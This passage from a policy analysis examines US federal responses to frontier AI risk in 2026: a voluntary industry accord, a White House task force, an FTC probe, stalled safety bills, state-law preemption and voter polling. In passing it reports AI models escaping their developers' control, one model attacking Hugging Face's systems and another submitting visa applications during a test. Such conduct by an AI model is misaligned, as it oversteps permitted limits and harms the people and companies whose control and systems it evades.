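The accord has no penalty for a breach. Trump called it "morally binding", and Johnson described it as "a statement of principles". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote Trump on why the companies would comply anyway: "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake". He also expected them to police each other. Rivals do have a reason to publicize each other's accidents, but they can't see into one another's training runs, and all six companies have an interest in avoiding a scandal that might lead to a law.

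Trump argued that the models are too complex for outside inspectors. That seems inconsistent with an accord that depends on outside auditors, and British government testers had found troubling behavior in two companies' models that summer. Trump did say that the authorities would "nab" people who put AI to bad use, naming the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. It isn't clear that this would cover a developer who loses control of a model, as had been happening since July.

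A company that causes harm can still be sued under ordinary law. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the attack on Hugging Face, and Duball reports that the plaintiffs argue that a model acting on its own is no defense. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its share sale that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The threat of damages may make companies more careful than the accord does, even if lawsuits are slow.

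Supporters of the accord mostly present it as a beginning. Zuckerberg called it "a start", and the text includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a path toward self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Amodei said after signing that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

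### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump had said that about ten people would watch over the whole enterprise. On Sunday 4 October, the day before the poll closed, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, Scott Kupor, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense. Trump said the force would consult consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

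The task force had a case almost immediately. A State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this prompted the task force's first action. Its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The warning was much sharper than anything Trump had said at the White House two weeks earlier.

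The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Michael is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of hacks and other failures. The president's science advisers are to write a report on cybersecurity, biological risks, and "model control and accountability". According to the White House, the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

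The early-warning system is welcome, but it also shows what the government lost when Trump repealed Biden's order in January 2025. That order had required companies to share safety information. Twenty-one months later, Trump's officials were building another channel for information from the same companies, with no new rule requiring them to use it.

Dates for the promises came on 3 December, after the task force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the schedule from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have held a meeting of its board committee. The companies set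 no date for the auditors to finish, and the promises remain voluntary.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC is the main exception to the voluntary approach. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly sought documents on the companies' safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Anthropic said the investigation might be expensive and force it to change how it designs its models.

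The FTC can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, so a company can't ignore one as it could a question from the task force. The investigation rests on the agency's longstanding power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices, so it needed no new AI law. That power could also give the September accord some force that its text lacks, because a company that publicly promises an independent audit and then quietly drops it may have deceived its customers. The FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them, which is easier to argue about a privacy policy than about a board committee.

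Consumer law is poorly suited to the larger danger. To call a practice unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. That test might cover a model that breaks into another company's servers, depending on whose data it reaches, but probably not one that is becoming harder to control and hasn't yet hurt anybody. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first offense of this kind. It gets an order that tells the company what to change, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

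Ferguson now leads the agency that is investigating two of the signatories and helps lead the task force that relies on their cooperation. His double role could make the companies take voluntary requests more seriously, but it could also make them more guarded about what they report if they expect it to come up later in a subpoena.

### Does the administration take the risk seriously?

Four federal measures deal directly with the most advanced models, and they differ in how far the government can insist.

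| Measure | What companies do | Can the government compel them? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | give security agencies early access to models | no |
| September 2026 accord | set controls, hire auditors, form board committees | no |
| Task force's warning system | report hacks and other failures | not under any new rule |
| FTC investigation | hand over documents and give testimony | yes |

The administration has chosen not to go further in several ways. It has not sought the power to block a dangerous model, which even Anthropic has asked the government to take. It advised Congress against a new regulator, and it has tried to weaken state laws without a federal safety law to replace them.

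The 57% figure predates part of the administration's current record on AI. Respondents could have heard about the accord, and a few of them about the task force. They could not have known about the task force's warning to companies or the December deadlines, and the FTC had not yet confirmed its investigation. These additions do not seem to have won many people over, though. In a November Reuters/Ipsos poll, which asked a different question, 56% of registered voters disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

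Defenders and critics agree on most of the facts, including that models have escaped their developers' controls, that the accord is voluntary, and that no federal agency can stop a launch on safety grounds. They also largely agree that AI is dangerous, since Trump's own task force has commissioned a report on how to keep models under control. They disagree about how long the country can wait for rules. The administration is betting that the companies' self-interest, with some pressure from Clayton and Ferguson, will keep them careful until it knows enough to write good rules. The critics think a serious accident may come first.

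The poll combined two criticisms, "not at all" and "not seriously enough," and the second is much stronger. "Not at all" is hard to defend because the administration has subpoenaed two leading developers and set up a task force under its intelligence director. But the companies remain free to refuse nearly everything it has asked of them, which supports "not seriously enough." The new deadlines will be a small test, since it should be clear by February 2027 whether all six companies have hired an auditor. A harder test will come when one of those auditors finds that a company's controls don't work and the company wants to release its model anyway.

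## What Congress had done and why it had passed no AI safety law

No federal law requires AI developers to hire auditors, so the six companies' promise to do so is voluntary. By 5 October 2026, when Ipsos finished polling voters, Congress had passed laws on fake nude images, the government's own use of AI, and funding for chips and research. It had not required developers of the most powerful models to test them, report accidents or stop when something went wrong.

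The 54% of registered voters who faulted Congress may have had different people in mind. Republicans controlled both chambers, so a Democrat may have meant Speaker Mike Johnson, while a Republican may have meant the Senate Democrats or Congress in general. The figure also doesn't distinguish between the members who wrote safety bills and the leaders who didn't schedule votes on them.

### What Congress had enacted

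The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes. Tikhonovsky, in *President Trump Signs AI Deepfake Act into Law*, calls it the first US law to substantially regulate a type of AI-generated content. Online platforms must remove a reported image within 48 hours, according to IPWatchdog's *The IP Legislation That Shaped 2025 and Prospects for the New Year* (2025). The Justice Department prosecutes offenders and the FTC polices the platforms, which had until May 2026 to comply, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities*. The House passed the act by 409 votes to 2, so Congress can agree on AI when the harm is easy to picture. But the act covers how people use a model's output and doesn't regulate how a developer trains or contains the model.

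Congress has put other AI measures into its annual defense policy act. The fiscal 2026 act passed the House 312–112 and the Senate 77–20, and Trump signed it on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. It requires intelligence agencies to track their AI models and evaluate them for safety, and sets similar standards for those agencies' use of public models such as ChatGPT, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. It also restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced AI and chips. The testing rules cover only the government's own use of AI, so a developer can still sell the same model to everyone else without any federal test.

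Most of the remaining laws deal with funding or trade. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 put $280 billion toward semiconductors and research, a 2018 law lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of advanced chips, and the budget act of July 2025 funded military and scientific uses of AI.

Between 2023 and 2025, 14 states enacted 27 AI laws that affect private developers or the businesses that use their systems, while Congress enacted one, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage*. That act was still the only enacted law in *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026), a list of selected AI bills by the law firm Steptoe. On 28 September, just before the poll, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only thing Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" measure on AI's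 electricity costs.

### The bills that stalled

Members had written plenty of stronger bills. Three of them cover the main approaches, which are testing, liability and a national standard.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | What developers would face | Enforcement | Status at the time of the poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Sens. Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | federal testing of the most advanced models | no release without taking part; fines of at least $1 million a day | no vote in the full Senate |
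| AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Sens. Dick Durbin (D), Josh Hawley (R) | liability for defective AI products | lawsuits by victims and by federal and state attorneys general | no vote in the full Senate |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Reps. Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | safety plans, audits and incident reports | fines; emergency orders to suspend a model | in committee |

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy run a program to test AI models for dangers such as loss of control. Developers would have to take part before releasing a model, but the model would not have to pass. The department would then advise Congress on permanent rules. After the incidents of summer 2026, the two senators pressed their leaders for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter that Solender (2026) first reported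 in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

The AI LEAD Act would treat an AI system as a product, like a car or a ladder, so a person it harmed could sue the developer for a defective design or for failing to warn of a danger. This suits harms with an identifiable victim and doesn't need a regulator who understands the technology. But a court can award damages only after the harm has happened, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

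The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the three. Obernolte, from California, and Trahan, from Massachusetts, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members of each party, as listed in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Its duties grow with the size of the developer, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

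- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) must publish a report on its abilities and risks by the time it is released, and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan, follow it, and undergo an independent audit every year.
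- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a developer must also hire a government-licensed inspector, who can see its unredacted records at any time.

An inspector who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Anthropic asked for this blocking power in September.

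Breaking the audit or reporting rules could cost a developer $1 million per violation per day, and defying an emergency order $10 million. OpenAI's reported second-quarter revenue averaged about $74 million a day, so a $1 million fine would be a little over 1% of a day's revenue and a $10 million fine about 14%. The smaller fine might not stop a company racing a competitor, but the larger one probably would, especially since willfully defying an order would also be a crime.

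The act's list of reportable incidents includes loss of control, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the summer's attack on Hugging Face. An emergency order would have required a foreseeable risk of a single incident causing at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. No published account of the attack describes harm on that scale, though the secretary could have argued that the next escape might cause it.

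Other proposals were simpler or more drastic. Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted every AI company to build in a "kill switch" that a person could activate. Sen. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned his own kill switch bill, and Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Senators said in mid-September that none of the bills before them was moving, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

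### The fight over state laws

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from writing some rules of their own. Congress had been fighting over such preemption since 22 May 2025, when the House voted 215–214 for a budget package that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulations. The ban came with no federal safety rules to replace the state rules it would block. Using a budget package was attractive because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 votes.

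Senate rules require everything in such a package to affect the federal budget, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, tied the ban to broadband money. States that wanted a share of the new funds would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about protections for children and for musicians whose voices AI can copy. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions, then backed out. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

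The vote makes senators look more united than they were. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban after his deal with Blackburn collapsed, but he continued to support preemption. The budget became law without the ban three days after the vote.

Republicans tried again that November to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Their leaders considered adding preemption to the defense act, but it wasn't in the final text, and Trump turned instead to his executive order against state laws.

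In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan took a different approach with a draft called the Great American AI Act, which combined preemption with federal safety duties. It would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called the proposal a "non-starter". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state.

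The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft into the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from placing new obligations on developers concerning openness about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate the people and businesses that use AI, and enforce their ordinary laws. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. However, the sponsors' summary gives no end date for preemption, so the preemption may be narrower than in the June draft but last longer.

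The summary lists three state laws as targets. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, also requires safety plans and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has since enacted SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, groups SB 315 with the other two as a law on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting.

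### Why people who agree on the risk disagree about preemption

Hawley and Trahan both think advanced AI is dangerous, but they differ on how much state action matters. Hawley wants mandatory federal testing and opposed the 2025 ban on state laws, while Trahan wants mandatory audits and accepted some preemption of state law to get them.

The case for a single national law is especially strong for catastrophic risks. A model that escapes in California can attack a company in Texas, and a developer can't train a separate version for each state. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and can stop a model everywhere at once. California's law requires reports but has no emergency orders like those in the FRONTIER Act, so someone who cares mainly about catastrophe might give up the California law to get the federal one.

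The case against preemption depends on how far people trust Congress and federal officials to keep the rules strong. A state can add to a federal law that sets only a minimum if it proves too weak, but under preemption the state has to wait for Congress to act again. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the June draft for taking catastrophic risk seriously but still opposed its preemption. A national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts," he said in a story carried by ArcaMax. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

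The FRONTIER Act addresses some of this criticism by preempting state law only where it sets federal duties. It also lets state attorneys general help enforce those duties. But members of Congress would have to vote before knowing how strict the law would be, because officials would have 180 days to write several of the main rules. A future official could also raise the size thresholds so that fewer companies were covered. Anyone who doubts this administration or the next therefore has good reason to want state regulation as a backup.

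### Why nothing passed

Johnson pointed to the speed of technical change, and in September he also argued that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Trump went further and called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive while the president still opposed regulation.

Congress had passed no AI safety law despite having plenty of proposals. On 16 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans urged House leaders to act and said committees had already approved "dozens of bipartisan bills" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). That somewhat overstates how ready Congress was, because the FRONTIER Act was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it had been since the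 day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

Critics also blame the election calendar. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that the House planned to leave in mid-September and return after the election, and that some Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards. The recess helps explain why Congress didn't respond to the September warnings, but the Hawley–Blumenthal bill had already waited a year by then.

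The Senate's 60-vote rule is also an obstacle, but it didn't directly defeat any of the three main bills, because none of them reached a vote. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Skipping the Senate's usual steps normally requires the consent of every senator, so the failed attempts show that the bills had determined opponents, though perhaps only a few.

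The effect of lobbying is harder to judge. AI companies and their investors had spent heavily on the midterm campaigns, and much of the industry wanted preemption. Yet Congress had refused to pass preemption for over a year, even though the president supported it, so the industry could not get everything it wanted. But blocking a bill is easier than passing one, and lobbyists may have helped keep safety bills off the agenda in ways that leave no public record. The companies also disagreed with each other, since Anthropic was asking for binding rules.

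The record best supports the view that Congress passed no AI safety law because of its Republican leaders. They decided what came to a vote, shared much of Trump's opposition to new rules, and had little reason to split their party weeks before an election. Preemption made it easier for them to wait because it divided members who might otherwise have demanded a vote together. Solender points out that Congress has passed large bipartisan laws after crises, including the 2022 gun safety law. The summer's AI incidents hadn't killed anyone or shut down a city, so leaders could still put off a decision.

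### After the election

Democrats won majorities in both chambers on 3 November but don't take control until January 2027. The outgoing Congress had passed no general AI safety law by early December. One possible way to pass a smaller measure was to add it to the fiscal 2027 defense bill. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had filed an amendment to that bill on "collaboration on adversarial threats and AI security risks". The Congressional Record on GovInfo lists it as submitted but not voted on.

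Senate Democrats spent much of November arguing about how to move quickly in the new Congress, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). The argument became part of a leadership contest when Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged the party's Senate leader, Chuck Schumer of New York, on 12 November. A week later, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men that the Senate was "acting too slowly". He asked for a plan ready on the first day, including outside evaluation of AI systems, and suggested a special Senate committee on AI. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026), he also asked them to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

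Van Hollen's reply went further than Hickenlooper had asked. He wants mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies, liability for developers, and a ban on self-improvement that could let AI agents evade human control. He would also set up a joint congressional committee and revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress its own technical advice until 1995, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*. He also blames the Senate's procedures. According to Popli (2026), in *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*, he said the Senate "moves like a glacier" and wants to stop bills that powerful companies dislike from stalling indefinitely.

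Schumer's spokesperson promised "comprehensive legislation" and said Schumer had been working for months on an agenda for January. His earlier attempt, a series of AI forums he held as majority leader in 2023, led to a list of priorities in 2024 but no general safety law. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, think he was wrong to do much of that work in private. Public hearings might have put more pressure on senators, but they wouldn't have resolved the disagreements over what a law should contain.

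Before the election, Lieu had privately proposed a bipartisan House committee on AI in case Democrats won. A majority can create a committee in its own chamber without the president, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 seats. They would also need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. Hawley and Kennedy, both Republicans, might supply two of the missing votes for a testing or kill switch bill. Trump has wanted preemption since 2025, and offering it may be the likeliest way to get his signature, but doing so would lose some Democratic votes.

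## Is the verdict about AI or about Trump?

Trump was unpopular when Ipsos asked registered voters about AI, and voters rate unpopular presidents badly on nearly everything. A skeptic can argue that the 57% who faulted his administration were mostly giving their opinion of him, and that a question about trade or road repairs would have produced similar results.

Other Reuters/Ipsos polls provide good initial support for this argument. In August 2026, Ipsos found that 63% of registered voters disapproved of Trump's job performance. Ipsos (2026) found the same percentage on 6–9 November, just after the election. Both polls also asked about particular issues, so they show how respondents rated Trump on those issues shortly before and after the October poll.

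| Disapprove of Trump on… | Registered voters, August | Registered voters, November | Republicans, August | Republicans, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| his job overall | 63% | 63% | 18% | 23% |
| crime | 52% | 50% | 14% | 12% |
| immigration | 55% | 55% | 15% | 15% |
| foreign policy | 59% | 60% | 21% | 22% |
| Iran | – | 63% | – | 31% |
| the economy | 66% | 67% | 30% | 34% |
| cost of living | 70% | 72% | 39% | 45% |
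| inflation | 72% | 74% | 43% | 48% |

In this table, only crime and immigration have lower figures than the 57% for AI in October. AI doesn't seem to have hurt Trump more than other subjects did, and it hurt him much less than prices did.

However, the questions differ. Someone who thinks Trump takes AI very seriously but has handled it badly would disapprove of him and not be counted in the 57%. The 57% would also include any Trump supporter who wants a bit more caution but doesn't disapprove of him. These groups can't be separated using the totals alone, but Republicans' answers help.

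### Republicans who fault a president they support

About a third of Republicans faulted the administration on AI risk in October, but only 18% had disapproved of Trump overall in August. The 15-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The margin of error on the difference is about 5 points if the October poll was as large as June's, and about 7 if it was as small as August's.

The dates matter more, because Trump lost some Republicans during the autumn. Measured against November's 23%, the gap is only 10 points. The two groups also differ slightly, because Ipsos's party columns cover all adults and the October figures cover registered voters. If registered Republicans are more loyal to Trump than unregistered ones, the true gap is wider.

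If the gap is 10 to 15 points, at least that share of Republicans faulted the administration on AI without disapproving of Trump. Republicans are roughly 37% of registered voters, so this group makes up about 4 to 6 points of the 57% who faulted the administration. That leaves at most 53% who faulted it and also disapprove of Trump. Since 63% of voters disapprove of him, at least 10% of all voters disapprove of him but didn't fault his administration on AI risk. This is rough arithmetic across separate polls, but it suggests that a fair number of people judge Trump and his AI policy separately.

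A third of Republicans criticized Trump on AI, but this doesn't show that AI is a special weakness for him among them. Republicans criticize him on plenty of subjects while still approving of him overall. A third is close to the 30–34% who disapproved of him on the economy and well below the share who disapproved on inflation. The comparison rules out the skeptic's strongest claim, that people simply repeat their verdict on Trump whatever the subject, but his general unpopularity may still make voters readier to believe that he is getting AI wrong too.

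### Approval of Trump on AI

A pollster asked 1,007 likely voters about AI and Trump together on 15–16 September. The one-page results, *Trump and AI* (2026), don't name the pollster, but it was almost certainly the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that publishes polls on AI regulation. The method note describes an "online sample" of likely voters "fielded over web panels", and the institute's *New Polling* (2026) uses the same words for a poll the institute says it conducted in January. The institute's toplines for January (*Generic Toplines*, 2026) and June (AI Policy Institute, 2026) also include the same question about Trump's job performance and present the party results in the same way.

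| Likely voters, 15–16 September | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve of Trump overall | 37% | 4% | 32% | 77% |
| disapprove of Trump overall | 61% | 95% | 63% | 23% |
| approve of Trump on AI policy | 19% | 4% | 15% | 40% |
| disapprove of Trump on AI policy | 52% | 86% | 50% | 18% |
| unsure about Trump on AI policy | 29% | 10% | 36% | 42% |

Trump's approval on AI was about half his overall approval, but fewer people disapproved of him on AI than in general. This is because 29% were unsure about his handling of AI, while hardly anyone was unsure about his overall performance. Most Republicans who liked Trump didn't disapprove of him on AI, and many gave no opinion.

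Democrats had far fewer doubts, and the skeptic has a point about them. Nearly nine in ten Democrats probably hadn't followed federal AI policy closely enough to judge it. In early October, 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about Trump's order renaming AI "super intelligence", according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). Many Democrats probably based their answer on their opinion of Trump instead.

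Two other questions in the September survey help explain why a third of Republicans might fault the administration when only 18% disapproved of Trump on AI. When asked about priorities in AI, 73% of Republicans said they put safety first and 18% said innovation. Only 28% said Trump put safety first, while 42% said he put innovation first. At least 15% of Republicans must therefore have put safety first and believed that Trump put innovation first. Such voters could easily say that Trump doesn't take the risks seriously enough without being ready to say they "disapprove".

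The survey has weaknesses. Web panels usually consist of volunteers, the institute has a stake in showing that people want AI rules, and the margin of error is 4 points for the whole sample and larger for each party. But other pollsters found similar disapproval. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, surveyed Americans on 1–5 October, almost the same days as Reuters and Ipsos, and found that 52% disapproved of Trump on AI and 33% approved. In the November Reuters/Ipsos poll that EconoTimes reported, 56% of registered voters disapproved and 26% approved.

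That leaves 18% of voters in November who did neither. Ipsos's summary of Trump's ratings from 6–9 November lists seven issues without AI, so the AI figure may come from a different survey that month. Compared with the ratings in that summary, 56% disapproval is close to immigration (55%), while 26% approval is below the economy (29%). A critic of Trump will quote the approval figure and a defender the disapproval figure, and both will be right. (An AP-NORC poll put disapproval among all adults at 67%, as Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported.)

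### Is worry about AI partisan too?

Voters may dislike Trump's handling of AI because they already worry about AI. If so, a party gap in worry would lead to a party gap in their verdicts. An Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September did find a gap in worry, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans saying the risks of AI were very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

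The 24-point difference between Democrats and Republicans is large, but the parties differed by 68 points in their disapproval of Trump on AI policy that same week. Worry about AI alone could hardly produce so wide a gap, so opinion of Trump, or of his party, must account for much of it.

Worry about AI also predates Trump's second term. In August 2023, when Joe Biden was president, the AI Policy Institute released a YouGov poll in which majorities of both parties' voters were worried about AI risks and supported federal regulation. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 56% of voters wanted a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% did not. Trump can't have caused those answers, but they show only that people wanted rules under a Democrat too. We don't know how many would have said Biden took the risks too lightly.

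Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 Republicans' views had improved and Democrats' had become much worse, according to a May story on the Axios Harris Poll in The Washington Times (2026). That fits the skeptic's account, since Trump had returned to office and embraced the industry in between. But Democrats may instead have been reacting to the government dropping rules they wanted.

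The best evidence that opinions of AI matter in their own right comes from a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether "the government" had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, without naming Trump. Overall, 65% said too little, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. The answers varied even more with what people expected from AI:

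| Expected impact of AI on the US over ten years | Say the government has done too little |
|---|---|
| very positive | 43% |
| somewhat positive | 47% |
| equally positive and negative | 57% |
| somewhat negative | 79% |
| very negative | 83% |

The two ends of this table are 40 points apart, compared with 24 points between the parties. Party alone explains the larger gap poorly, because a group made up entirely of typical Democrats would reach only 77%, and a group of typical Republicans would not fall below 53%. Only 84 people expected a very positive impact, so the 43% is imprecise, but the 154 who expected a somewhat positive one answered in nearly the same way. People who fear AI are much more likely to think the government is doing too little about it, which would not be true if the question merely measured people's opinion of whoever was in power.

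### Do voters trust the Democrats more?

Dissatisfaction with Washington's handling of AI does not seem to be just dislike of Trump, because Democrats had gained little from it by the spring. NBC News asked 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March 2026 which party was better on AI. Republicans got 20% and Democrats 19%, The Washington Times (2026) reported. A third of voters said neither party was adequate, and another 24% saw little difference between them.

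The result depends heavily on whether the pollster lets people reject both parties. In a poll of 1,001 registered voters on 17–20 April, Fox News (2026) reported 51% for the Democrats and 46% for the Republicans, with only 3% picking neither. Among Republicans, 84% chose their own party and 13% chose the Democrats. When pressed to choose, most people pick their own party, but the NBC result suggests that many do so without much conviction.

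By October the Democrats had a clearer lead on AI. Navigator Research found that 32% of Americans trusted them on the issue and 23% trusted Trump and the Republicans, while 44% trusted neither or were unsure. Only 20% had no preferred party on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy, so party preferences on AI were much less settled. Some of the 44% may distrust both parties, while others may never have thought about the issue. But with so many people unwilling to choose the Democrats, the October verdict can't have come only from support for them.

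The public's complaints also reach beyond politicians, since an even larger share, nearly three in four, had faulted technology companies in September.

### The 54% for Congress

A skeptic can discount the 54% for the Republican-led Congress in the same way. The two totals are so close that many voters may have answered both questions with their overall opinion of Republicans in Washington.

The missing party split on Congress would be especially useful. If far more than a third of Republicans faulted Congress, that would suggest they were unhappy with lawmakers and that loyalty to Trump had softened their answers about his administration. If fewer did, the partisan reading would look stronger.

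Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, so Ipsos could also test this by asking the same question about Congress again in the spring. If Democrats became content with Congress and Republicans became critical before it had done anything about AI, party loyalty would be driving much of the answer. If the total stayed near 54% with similar party splits, voters would seem to be judging the lack of a law. Ipsos would have to ask early, because a new AI law would give people a good reason to change their minds. Some would notice if Congress did nothing, since 52% of Americans in the post-election Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted the Democrats to focus on regulating AI and 19% did not (Walker, 2026, *Post-Midterm Poll Finds That Two-Thirds of Americans Disapprove of Trump*).

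### How to separate the two readings

A similar test for the White House won't be possible until January 2029 at the earliest, when a Democrat might become president. By then AI will have changed so much that voters might answer differently for reasons unrelated to the president's party.

The Annenberg survey asked people to imagine that Kamala Harris had won in 2024. On regulating AI, 42% thought she would have done a better job than Trump, 33% a worse one and 24% about the same. The "about the same" share was the highest among eight issues, compared with 7% on immigration. Even so, 73% of Democrats said Harris would have done better and 68% of Republicans said worse. At least 21% of Republicans thought both that the government had regulated AI too little and that Harris would have done a worse job. They may have expected her to write bad rules, but many people seem to have answered with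 their party in mind.

A better test would be an experiment in which Ipsos asks a random half of its sample whether "the Trump administration" takes AI risks seriously enough and asks the other half about "the federal government". The two halves would differ only by chance, so any difference in their answers too large to be chance would be due to the name. With 3,600 registered voters, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.3 points overall and a little over 5 among Republicans.

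The overall difference could be misleading, though, because Trump's name probably pushes the parties in opposite directions. Suppose, for illustration, that changing "the Trump administration" to "the federal government" lowers the share of Democrats who find fault from 85% to 70% and raises the share of Republicans from 33% to 50%. If independents didn't change, the total would rise by only about 1.5 points, which could be misread as showing that Trump's name made no difference.

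The Annenberg figures are weak evidence that something like this happens among Republicans. In the spring, 53% of them said "the government" had regulated AI too little, but in October only about a third said the Trump administration was taking the risks too lightly. The questions and dates differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the difference counts somewhat against the skeptic. Trump's name may have lowered Republican criticism by more than it raised Democratic criticism. If so, the 57% understates how many voters think Washington is too relaxed about AI.

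Ipsos could run a cheaper test on answers it may already have. Its Reuters polls normally ask whether people approve of Trump. If the October poll did, Ipsos could look only at voters who approve of him and compare those who worry about loss of control with those who don't. If the worried voters fault the administration much more often, dislike of Trump is unlikely to be the reason.

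## How firm are the fears about jobs and humanity's future?

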